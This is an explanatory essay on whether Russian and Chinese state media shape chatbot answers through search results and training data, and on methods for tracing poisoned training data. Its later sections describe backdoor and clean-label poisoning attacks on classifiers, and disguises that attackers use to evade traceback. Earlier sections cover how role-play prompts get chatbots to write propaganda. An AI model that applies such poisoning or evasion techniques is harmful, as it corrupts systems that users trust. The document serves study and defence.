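Alyukov and colleagues expected grooming to show up across all types of question, but grooming through search also predicts citations on narrow questions. Their expectation would be reasonable if planted pages regularly outranked good ones. On a well-covered topic, though, a Pravda page has to compete in search rankings with the BBC, Reuters and hundreds of other outlets, so a groomer would do best where there was little competition.

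VIGINUM saw this pattern in ordinary Google results before anyone tested the chatbots. The French site came first for "leader palestine syndicate", a narrow search about current events, but did not appear near the top for general searches such as "France Ukraine". We would expect chatbots' citations to follow the same pattern whether or not the operator hoped to reach chatbots. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the pattern should hardly change our view of the operator's aims.

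A campaign can also create a data void by inventing an event. Reliable outlets have no reason to cover something that did not happen, so for a time the only pages about it are false. Lawfare gives the example of a Danish F-16 pilot who never existed. In October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video. In such a case the void is part of the manipulation, although the video's makers may only have been trying to reach voters.

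Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that Pravda does. They would expect such a campaign to concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda's sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a fair argument against careful targeting, but a weaker one against an operator who publishes everything and relies on search engines to return its articles where there is little other coverage, which would be easier than looking for the gaps. Bulk publishing is not evidence of an intent to influence chatbots, however, because an operator with no interest in them might also publish everything.

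The researchers' results are good evidence that Pravda pages rarely reached these four chatbots' answers and had little influence when they did. The results also somewhat support the idea that the pages appear because there is little other coverage of a topic. But the paper's title goes further, attributing the references to "information gaps, not manipulation". To support that claim, the researchers would need evidence about the operator, such as instructions to staff, or pages that were useful to crawlers (programs that collect web pages) but not to human readers.

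### Russian sources in the Latvian election

Data voids do not fully explain why chatbots cite Russian state sources. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) found that chatbots did not cite these sources mainly on subjects that other outlets had neglected. The study, for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, covered 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

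The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were from openly Russian state media and institutions. The assistants rarely told users that a source belonged to a state, though their answers were generally factual.

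The share of answers with such citations did not rise before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the differences came mainly from how the assistants choose sources, not from coordinated interference. The steady share is evidence against a campaign timed for the election. It is weaker evidence against influence from a network that publishes thousands of articles every day of the year, since constant publishing would also keep the share steady. The 1% figure is stronger evidence that Pravda mattered little here.

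These findings do not fit the data-void explanation neatly either, although a topic that is well documented in Latvian and English can still have few independent sources in Russian. An assistant that searches in Russian to answer a Russian question would then find mostly state media. Engineers could test this by having the assistant search in English or Latvian and then answer in Russian. If the citations of state media largely disappeared, the language of the search would be the main cause.

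Two comparisons support the view that language matters. In the same study, 20.9% of Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election cited hostile-state sources, well above the rates for English and Latvian answers in Latvia, though this compares different countries and elections. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026), which puts the same questions to models in several languages, found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian-language answers and none of the 98 matching English ones. It cautions that a saved search result does not prove that the model read or used the page.

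Most of these sources probably belong to the background corpus. The news agency TASS has written propaganda for people since long before chatbots existed. A chatbot that repeats it can mislead a voter as badly as one that was deliberately manipulated. But there may be no operation against the model to expose, so the remedy would be to change how the assistant chooses and labels its sources.

### Why the audits' rates differ

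*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports a far higher rate than Alyukov and colleagues found. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites had promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. Each model gave 128 answers, and Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

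One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. In one answer, Mistral said yes. Claude wrote that Russia's defence ministry had claimed this, that all the reports it could find came from Russian state media, and that it could not find independent confirmation. GDI counted both answers as repeating the claim, though it also recorded whether an answer gave a warning. Readers of Claude's answer would have learned that the claim was doubtful, and Alyukov and colleagues would presumably not have coded that answer as support.

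GDI's more detailed figures allow a fairer comparison. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers (0.70 × 0.28) and 34% of Mistral's (0.71 × 0.48). Both rates are still several times 5%, but GDI chose only subjects where it expected chatbots to have trouble.

The choice of denominator, the set of answers used to calculate a rate, matters just as much within a single study. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda citations in 8% of all answers, 27% of Copilot's answers, and 50% of Copilot's answers to the five questions that matched Pravda stories. The 50% figure is the rate under the worst conditions in the test, while the 8% figure depends on how many easy questions and resistant chatbots the researchers happened to include.

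The wording of a prompt can matter even more. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) tested four chatbots on seven false narratives about Armenia, in three languages. When they asked neutral questions, 7.2% of the answers were direct propaganda. The rate was lower, at 4.2%, when the question contained a false premise, perhaps because an obvious falsehood is easier to recognise. It was 53.3% when they told the chatbot to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and write an article.

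That test used the three kinds of prompt equally often, so the overall rate was about 22%. With the same chatbots and narratives, a mix of 90% neutral and 10% role-play prompts would have produced a rate of about 12%. Role-play prompts also measure something different from neutral ones, because a chatbot that writes propaganda on request is following the user's instructions. Its answer is poor evidence that anyone planted material for it to find.

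Even the error rate on neutral questions depended heavily on one claim. Of the 12 wrong answers to these questions, 11 concerned the claim that famous artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister. Fake videos of rock musicians had spread it in March 2026.

Researchers also have to decide how to classify answers that neither endorse a claim nor reject it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes an audit by the British think tank Demos that used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the group's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source. They rejected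 or debunked the claims in some way in 52%. The failure rate is about 17% or 48%, depending on whether the second group of answers counts as failures.

The table compares the main rates.

| Source | Questions | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims that Pravda had spread | Repeating the claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow and three broad questions | Confirming the claim | 5% |
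| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | Claims from a sanctioned group | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | Neutral questions about Armenia | Direct propaganda | 7.2% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | Role-play prompts about Armenia | Direct propaganda | 53.3% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
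| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Election questions in Russian | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% |

The chatbots also differed. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used a model that OpenAI had offered only to developers and had since retired. The rise from 5% in 2025 to 70% in 2026 therefore doesn't show that chatbots got worse or that Russian propagandists got better. To measure a trend, researchers would have to put the same questions to the same products at intervals and code the answers the same way.

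None of these rates measures how often ordinary users see such claims. That depends on what people ask, and Alyukov and colleagues call on AI companies to publish aggregated data about it.

### Blocking the suspect sites

GDI also ran a test close to an ablation, in which it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches and compared 34 answers with and without the list. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, with 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other.

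With so few answers, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. If the result holds up, the listed sites were not necessary for the false answers. Other sites may have carried the same claims, which is likely when a network copies its material. The model could also have reproduced a claim from its training data or followed the wording of the question. The same difficulty arose in Harnley, where removing either of the two sources left the warning in place.

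An investigator could extend the test by blocking the original publishers and the copies separately, then together, and then turning search off. If only the combined block stopped the false answers, either source alone would have been enough to produce them. If the false answers continued without search, the pages the chatbot retrieved could not be the whole cause.

### Leaked plans from another operator

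Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm under US, British and EU sanctions, provide direct evidence that Russian operators want to influence AI models. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen documents and screenshots, which show officials of the Russian presidential administration overseeing the firm's work. One file, "Projects 2026", lists a "self-filling knowledge base" aimed at Germany, which uses AI and already held more than 200,000 pages.

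This description alone does not establish the purpose, because a site with AI-written pages may not be meant for AI models to read. But Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* summarises a Bloomberg report on the leak, which says the plans included imitation encyclopedias and fake think tanks meant to rank highly in searches and feed manipulated material to AI models. The firm also proposed a Wikipedia-style site for Armenia.

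If the leaked files are genuine, the Social Design Agency planned LLM grooming in the full sense, because it wanted models to absorb the material. This makes it more plausible that other Russian operators have the same aim, but it does not show what TigerWeb, a different organization, or its unknown client intended with the Pravda sites. The closest connection in VIGINUM's report is that 304 automated accounts from Doppelgänger, a separate Russian campaign, shared six links to Pravda articles. Anyone can share a link, so this is much weaker evidence of common control than a shared advertising account.

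The files are also poor evidence of success. Laine and colleagues could not always tell who had written a document, and the firm boasts of tens of millions of views in reports on its own campaigns. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A count of 200,000 pages measures what the firm produced, not whether a chatbot ever read any of it. To find out, researchers would need the addresses of the German pages so they could look for them among the sources chatbots retrieve when asked about German politics.

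## State media in the training data

When a chatbot finds a Pravda page through search, it may cite the page, and engineers can block the site. If the model learned a claim in training, the claim comes with no citation, and blocking the site afterwards doesn't remove it. To prove that published text changed a model through training, investigators need evidence that an archive saved the text, that the developer trained the model on it, and that the training changed the model's answers, since none of these steps is guaranteed.

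### From the website to the archive

Much of the text used for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a small non-profit that has kept a free archive of web pages since 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main engineer as saying that the share of the web it covers is "very, very small".

Anyone can search the archive for a suspect site's address. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi describes searching the releases from 2013 to 2024, first for addresses containing "pravda" and then for 306 domains linked to the network. Searching for listed domains is more reliable, because unrelated newspapers also have "pravda" in their addresses and some of the network's sites may not.

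DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 articles from the network's English site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a list of pages that makes a site easier for crawlers to copy. Ordinary news sites also publish sitemaps for search engines, so the sitemap is weak evidence of the operator's aims. The increase also reflects a change at Common Crawl. The site had been adding pages since 2023, but the crawler began saving many more of them only in November 2024, probably because it had started to rate the site as more valuable.

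The 40,000 pages are a tiny part of the archive, since each monthly release contains about 2 billion pages. DFRLab still expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is plausible for subjects with little other coverage, but a page count isn't enough to establish it.

Some archived pages also contain no article text. DFRLab found none when it opened archived copies of sites from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations companies that distribute state media under other names. Many pages on these sites stay empty until the reader's browser runs JavaScript, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it.

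### Getting a model to finish an article

Before training, developers remove duplicates and pages they judge to be poor from the archive, and they rarely publish what is left. DFRLab therefore looked for memorised text in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only pretraining and continues any text it receives. The lab gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model wrote the rest.

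| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | No fair test, because most Pravda articles are newer than the model's training data |
| An RT article from January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No match |
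| Ordinary Glassbridge pages | Pages without article text | No match |
| A press release distributed through Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost word for word |

The article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. A long match like this is strong evidence that Llama was trained on the text, because the same opening could continue in many other ways. But the match doesn't show which copy Llama was trained on. The press release, about a documentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, also appeared on the distribution service PR Newswire, so the training data may have included that copy instead. A useful control would be to test equally formulaic articles from after December 2023, when Llama's training data ends. If the model completed those too, the test would be measuring how predictable the articles are.

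DFRLab concludes from its failed test for Reliable Russian News that a model doesn't necessarily train on what Common Crawl archives. The conclusion is true, but the test doesn't prove it, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. One estimate for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, is 1%. Suppose Llama could reproduce 1% of the Reliable Russian News articles it was trained on. An investigator who tried 50 of them would find no match about 60% of the time, and would need to try about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. DFRLab doesn't report how many it tried.

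Repetition also makes memorisation more likely. Common Crawl saved the RT article at least 17 times, but the 10,000 pages may have been thousands of different articles saved once or twice each. Llama could therefore have trained on all 10,000 pages without memorising any.

A successful completion doesn't show that the text changed the model's answers, either. Llama might recite the RT article and still say the story is false when asked about the laboratories. It might also have absorbed a claim from hundreds of articles without being able to recite any of them. DFRLab writes that "LLM training data has already been compromised", but its tests show only that Llama memorised a few texts from Russian and Chinese state media and some company contact details. They don't show that any model has trained on Pravda's articles or changed its answers because of them.

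### Government scripts on the Chinese web

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of all three stages in Chinese state media. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought.

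The researchers compared these articles with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the similarity of their five-word sequences reached 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same sequences in the same proportions. Two assistants checked pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of them, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

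The search matched about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to 1. But CulturaX also contains Wikipedia text copied onto other sites, and when the researchers searched for those copies in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

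Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Searching only the addresses of known government and news sites would therefore have missed most of this material. Such a search can still show that Common Crawl contains state media. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, summarises a 2025 study that found content there from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media domains.

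Most of the 3.1 million documents share only some passages with a state article, often standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese web.

### What commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues used a completion test like DFRLab's. DFRLab considers the test impossible with chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their later training obscures what the underlying model would write. Waight and colleagues still had some success with five commercial models, although Claude in particular often refused.

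The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were distinctive of the state articles and about as many from other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and measured the edit distance between its continuation and the real ending. Edit distance here is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. They counted a phrase as memorised if the distance was below 0.4, so a ten-character ending could contain three mistakes.

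The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The state phrases weren't easier to guess. In a sample of Chinese web pages, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one possible ending, compared with about 6% of the state openings. But some of the state phrases were slogans about Xi Jinping's thought, which a model could have learned from many different pages.

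Longer passages are better evidence that the models were trained on whole articles. The researchers took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences from each, and gave the models the first half. Together, the five models produced 50 close matches. Claude Opus produced 26 of these, including a passage about the loyalty of legal officials that it completed without a mistake.

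Some of the other matches are less convincing. Four models completed Xi's message of condolence after a plane fire in Moscow, but his message after the explosion in Beirut uses almost the same sentences. A model that had learned the formula could have completed either message without memorising it.

Even Claude Opus matched only about 0.4% of the 6,499 passages, although dozens of newspapers had printed each article. This is another reason not to conclude much from DFRLab's failure with Reliable Russian News, but a large base model may reproduce training text more readily than a chatbot.

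### Adding scripted news to a model

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2 13b, a small open model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length. They trained a third version on ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length.

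They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 training examples and used the same set of mostly English examples to teach all the copies to answer questions. They then asked the copies 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model without the extra training.

If the extra text made no difference, the new answer should win about half the time. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 examples, the researchers asked each version whether China was an autocracy. The version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

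This is causal evidence because the researchers controlled which text each version was trained on and kept the rest of the training the same. It works like a reverse ablation, adding a suspected cause instead of removing one. The effect also appeared in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

We can't conclude that 6,400 articles would have the same effect on a commercial model. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text that could outweigh them. The articles also came near the end of its training, which probably gave them more influence than earlier text. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese. The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

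Ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, even though the researchers had left out every page that closely resembled a state article. This could be because many Chinese writers are patriotic, because censors had removed criticism, or because the filter missed some official language. Whatever the reason, a commercial model might become more favourable from training on Chinese text that contained no scripted articles.

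### The same question in Chinese and English

The scripted news affected Llama's answers most in Chinese and in languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. Waight and colleagues reasoned that if commercial models had learned from the same kind of material, they too should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For questions about China, they picked the one originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

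When a language model was the judge, the figures for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The researchers found the same pattern with 822 prompts about Xi or the Chinese Communist Party, which people had typed into a free chatbot that used OpenAI's models.

The researchers controlled the language of the question, so we can be confident that asking in Chinese changes the answer. But they couldn't change what the commercial models were trained on, so the evidence that state media caused the difference is only correlational. The results for other countries make it unlikely that the models are just more positive about everything in Chinese. The difference could still come from patriotic writing by ordinary people, or from differences in how the companies fine-tuned their models in the two languages.

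The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, as its authors explain in Good Authority, and they have since repeated some of the tests on newer models. *Model Audit*, a page on the paper's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese.

The gap between languages was small for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only because its English answers were already very favourable to China. In *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares different models in the same language, it was the most favourable to China in both languages. A small gap can therefore mean that state media had little influence on a model, or that they influenced its answers in every language.

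*Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models also completed more of the state phrases, but part of this increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They also accepted a match anywhere in the reply, and a longer reply is more likely to contain one. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases in the same model is safer, since the researchers treated both the same way.

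### The comparison of 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the gap should be larger in countries with tighter control. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, both in the national language and in English.

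Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable or slightly less so. The pattern largely disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead, so it doesn't come from a general tendency to be positive in certain languages.

These results make ordinary patriotism a weaker explanation, since Norwegians and Finns are presumably patriotic too. But they are still a correlation, and only six of the 37 countries are in the lowest category for press freedom: India, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. These six differ from Norway and Finland in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of online text in their languages. People who fear punishment may also praise their government without being told what to say.

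Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the six sets of results together. The memorised passages are good evidence that commercial models were trained on some scripted news, and the Llama experiment shows that such news can shift a model's answers in the direction seen in the audits. Nobody yet knows how much of the gap in commercial models comes from scripted news. A developer could find out by removing the matching documents, retraining the model and comparing its answers with the original's. The researchers say that retraining many large models would be too expensive, but a developer could start with a small one.

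### Coordinated text written for people

The scripted articles appeared between 2012 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The officials who wrote the scripts were almost certainly trying to persuade newspaper readers, so the articles belong to the background corpus. Yet the coordination is far more obvious than anything researchers found on Moltbook. A detector that looks for identical text would immediately flag 30 newspapers that printed the same article on the same day, but this coordination doesn't show that anyone was trying to manipulate a model.

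Waight and colleagues compare the process to data poisoning, but write that it "does not necessarily require intent". They believe the influence on models has so far been unintentional, but DFRLab thinks the Pravda network is almost certainly intended to shape models' answers. If an article was published after ChatGPT's release, investigators can't tell from its date whether it was meant to influence models. Officials who have read about this research could keep issuing the same kind of scripts, now partly to influence models, and nothing in the text would show the change. To establish intent, investigators would need internal instructions or plans, like those in the files leaked from the Social Design Agency.

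Censorship is even harder to trace. If censors delete a critical article before Common Crawl can save it, the article never enters the training data, which may make the model's answers more favourable to the state. An investigator who searched the data for the cause would find only the articles that remained, and removing the scripted ones wouldn't restore the deleted criticism.

DFRLab recommends that developers audit archives such as Common Crawl and filter out harmful material before training. Blocking state media addresses would be simple, but it would miss most of the matching pages in CulturaX, which came from other sites. Removing every page with matching text would catch more, but it would also remove independent reporting that quotes official statements at length, and up to 24% of the Chinese pages on some political subjects.

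## Tracing a planted error to its training data

Retraining commercial models without scripted news would be expensive, but data attribution methods can estimate the effect of particular training examples more cheaply. Security researchers use these methods for traceback, working back from one harmful output to the training data that caused it. They have mostly tested traceback on classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, so it is easy to tell when the output is wrong.

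### Retraining without one example

Suppose a classifier for traffic signs labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. To find out whether a particular training image caused the error, a developer could train the model again without that image and compare the two models' answers. Checking every image this way would require a separate training run for each one. If each run took an hour, checking the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, would take almost six years. Training also involves random choices, so the developer would need to repeat each run to be sure that removing the image caused any difference.

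Even then, the test could miss the cause. Zhang (2025), in the dissertation *Diagnosing AI Misbehavior*, trained models on random parts of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. Removing up to half of the images did not change how strongly the model favoured the attacker's label, because enough poisoned images remained. Removing any single image, even a poisoned one, would therefore have had almost no effect. The same problem arose with the false warning about Harnley, because either of two sources was enough to cause the warning.

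One solution is to measure what an image adds to smaller training sets as well. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages an image's effect over training sets of every size and composition. But 20 images form more than a million sets, and each additional image doubles that number. Zhang trains models on a sample of random subsets and uses regression to estimate each image's average effect. If only a few images matter, the number of training runs needed grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. This is practical for small classifiers, but explaining one error still requires training many models.

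### Estimating the effect from the finished model

An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example without any retraining. It uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a label a high probability and high when it gives that label a low one. It also uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, that shows how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The formula is:

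**change in loss on the test input after removing z ≈ (1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)**

- z is the training example, and n is the number of training examples.
- g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z.
- g(test) is the gradient of the loss on the input under investigation, paired with the label the model gave it. The ᵀ means that we write this list as a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
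- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It shows how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Multiplying g(z) by its inverse, H⁻¹, and dividing by n estimates how far the parameters would move if z were absent.

A positive result means that removing z would raise the loss, so z helped the model arrive at its answer.

We can check the formula on a model that learns a single number by averaging its training data. If the data are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, the model learns 4. We define the loss on a value as half its squared distance from the model's number, so H is 1. The gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 for a test value of 10 and 4 − 12 = −8 for the training value of 12. The formula predicts that removing the 12 will raise the test loss by (−6 × −8)/5 = 9.6. When we retrain without the 12, the model learns 2 and the test loss rises from 18 to 32, an increase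 of 14. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the size, because it is accurate only when removing one example changes the model slightly.

Neural networks are much harder. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Two other approximations avoid calculating it:

- Gradient similarity compares g(z) with g(test) directly, usually at several points during training. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also made the model more likely to give the wrong answer.
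- Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen a group of examples. One way is to train it a little further, so that it gives every label the same probability for the examples in that group but still gives the original labels for the rest.

### Clearing innocent data until the poison is left

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method for tracing a misclassified input to the poisoned training data that caused the error. The investigator needs the model, all its training data, the input and the wrong label, but doesn't need to know the type of attack.

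The researchers first tried an influence function on a poisoned CIFAR-10 model, but its precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They attributed the poor accuracy to measuring each example's influence separately, since a poisoning attack usually needs many examples to work.

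Their own method therefore looks for groups of training examples. For each example, it calculates the gradient that would move the model towards giving every label the same probability. Examples that affected the model in similar ways have similar gradients, so a clustering program uses the gradients to divide the examples into two groups.

The investigators then unlearn each group separately and measure the model's loss on the attack input paired with the wrong label. If the loss falls or stays the same, the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, so the attack didn't depend on that group. They rule out the group, divide the remaining examples in two and repeat. When they can't rule out or divide anything further, they treat the remaining examples as the poison.

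Here is one round for an attack on CIFAR-10 in which 5,000 of the 50,000 images have a yellow square and the attacker's label. The group sizes are invented, but the losses are the averages that Shan and colleagues measured for this attack. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so we can convert between them.

| Group unlearned | Ordinary images in it | Poisoned images in it | Loss on the attack input | Probability of the attacker's label |
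|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 91% |
| A | 30,000 | 0 | 0.02 | 98% |
| B | 15,000 | 5,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |

The investigators clear group A and divide group B in the next round. This attack took an average of 3.2 rounds to trace.

Unlearning group A makes the attack stronger because it raises the share of poisoned images from 10% to 25%. Training looks for the lowest average loss over all the data. If α is the share of ordinary data, this average is α times the loss on ordinary data plus (1 − α) times the loss on poisoned data. When α falls, the poisoned data count for more, and the best model fits them at least as well as before. For a model that reaches the lowest possible average loss, Shan and colleagues prove that:

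**(α − α′) × (L − L′) ≥ 0**

L is the loss on poisoned data before the removal, and α′ and L′ are the values afterwards. The two differences can't have opposite signs. If the loss on poisoned data falls, the group the investigators removed must have had at least as large a share of ordinary data as the whole training set.

Real training only approximates this ideal, and the investigators have one attack input instead of the full range of poisoned data. In class slides on *Poison Forensics*, Evan Rose notes that one input is a good substitute in simple trigger attacks but may not be in more sophisticated attacks. Rose also questions whether a model has really forgotten an example when it gives every possible label equal probability.

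### Six attacks and several disguises

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks. In the first three attacks in the table, the attacker changes both the images and the labels. In the other three, called clean-label attacks, the attacker changes only the data, so a person checking the labels would see nothing wrong. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged. Each figure is an average over 1,000 misclassified inputs.

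| Attack | What the attacker does | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Adds a yellow square | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| | | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan | Adds a pattern optimised to work as a trigger | 2.6 million photos of faces | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical Backdoor | Uses photos of people wearing real glasses | 762 photos of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Makes tiny changes so that the model misclassifies one chosen image | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
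| | | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | Pursues the same aim by matching gradients | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| | | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Malware Backdoor | Marks programs so that malware passes as harmless | 600,000 Windows programs | 99.2% | 98.2% |

At these rates, if 5,000 images in CIFAR-10 carried the yellow square, the method would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 ordinary images. For comparison, the researchers adapted an existing defence, Neural Cleanse. It did nearly as well on this attack but found none of the poisoned photos in the attack with glasses.

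The poisoned photos that Poison Forensics missed in the glasses attack had little effect on the model. When the researchers repeated the attack without those photos, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of poisoned photos at random. The method therefore finds examples that affected the model, which may not be all the examples an attacker planted.

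The researchers also tested their method against attacks designed to evade it, assuming the attacker knew exactly how it worked. When they made the poisoned faces in the Trojan attack look more like ordinary data, precision fell only to 95.9%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%. Adding 10,000 decoy images between the poisoned and ordinary groups reduced precision to 94.1% and the attack's success rate to 21.0%. Splitting the poison into two groups or combining two triggers had little effect on the traceback. Even when half the training data were poisoned, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%. These results suggest that hiding from this method weakens the attack, at least with the disguises the researchers tried.

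### When several parties supply the data

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extended traceback to organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together while keeping their data secret from one another. Cryptography hides the data even from the computers that do the training, so nobody can inspect it for poison. UTrace identifies the organisation that supplied the poison but not the individual examples, because identifying those could reveal private information.

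Rose and colleagues prove that removing each organisation's data in turn and retraining can fail completely to reveal who supplied the poison. Suppose two organisations supply the same poisoned examples, and the model is flexible enough to fit the ordinary and the poisoned data equally well. The best model is the same whether poison makes up 20% of the data or 10%, so removing either organisation's data would leave it unchanged and both would appear innocent.

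UTrace uses gradient similarity instead. The training software saves compressed gradients at several checkpoints, and after an error each training example receives a score:

**score of z = sum over checkpoints of [learning rate × cosine of the angle between g(z) and g(attack)]**

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The score doesn't depend on how many other organisations hold copies of z. UTrace averages only each organisation's highest-scoring examples, so that thousands of ordinary examples don't dilute a few poisoned ones.

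Rose and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten simulated data owners. The table shows the share of malicious owners that UTrace identified, with results for approximate unlearning in brackets.

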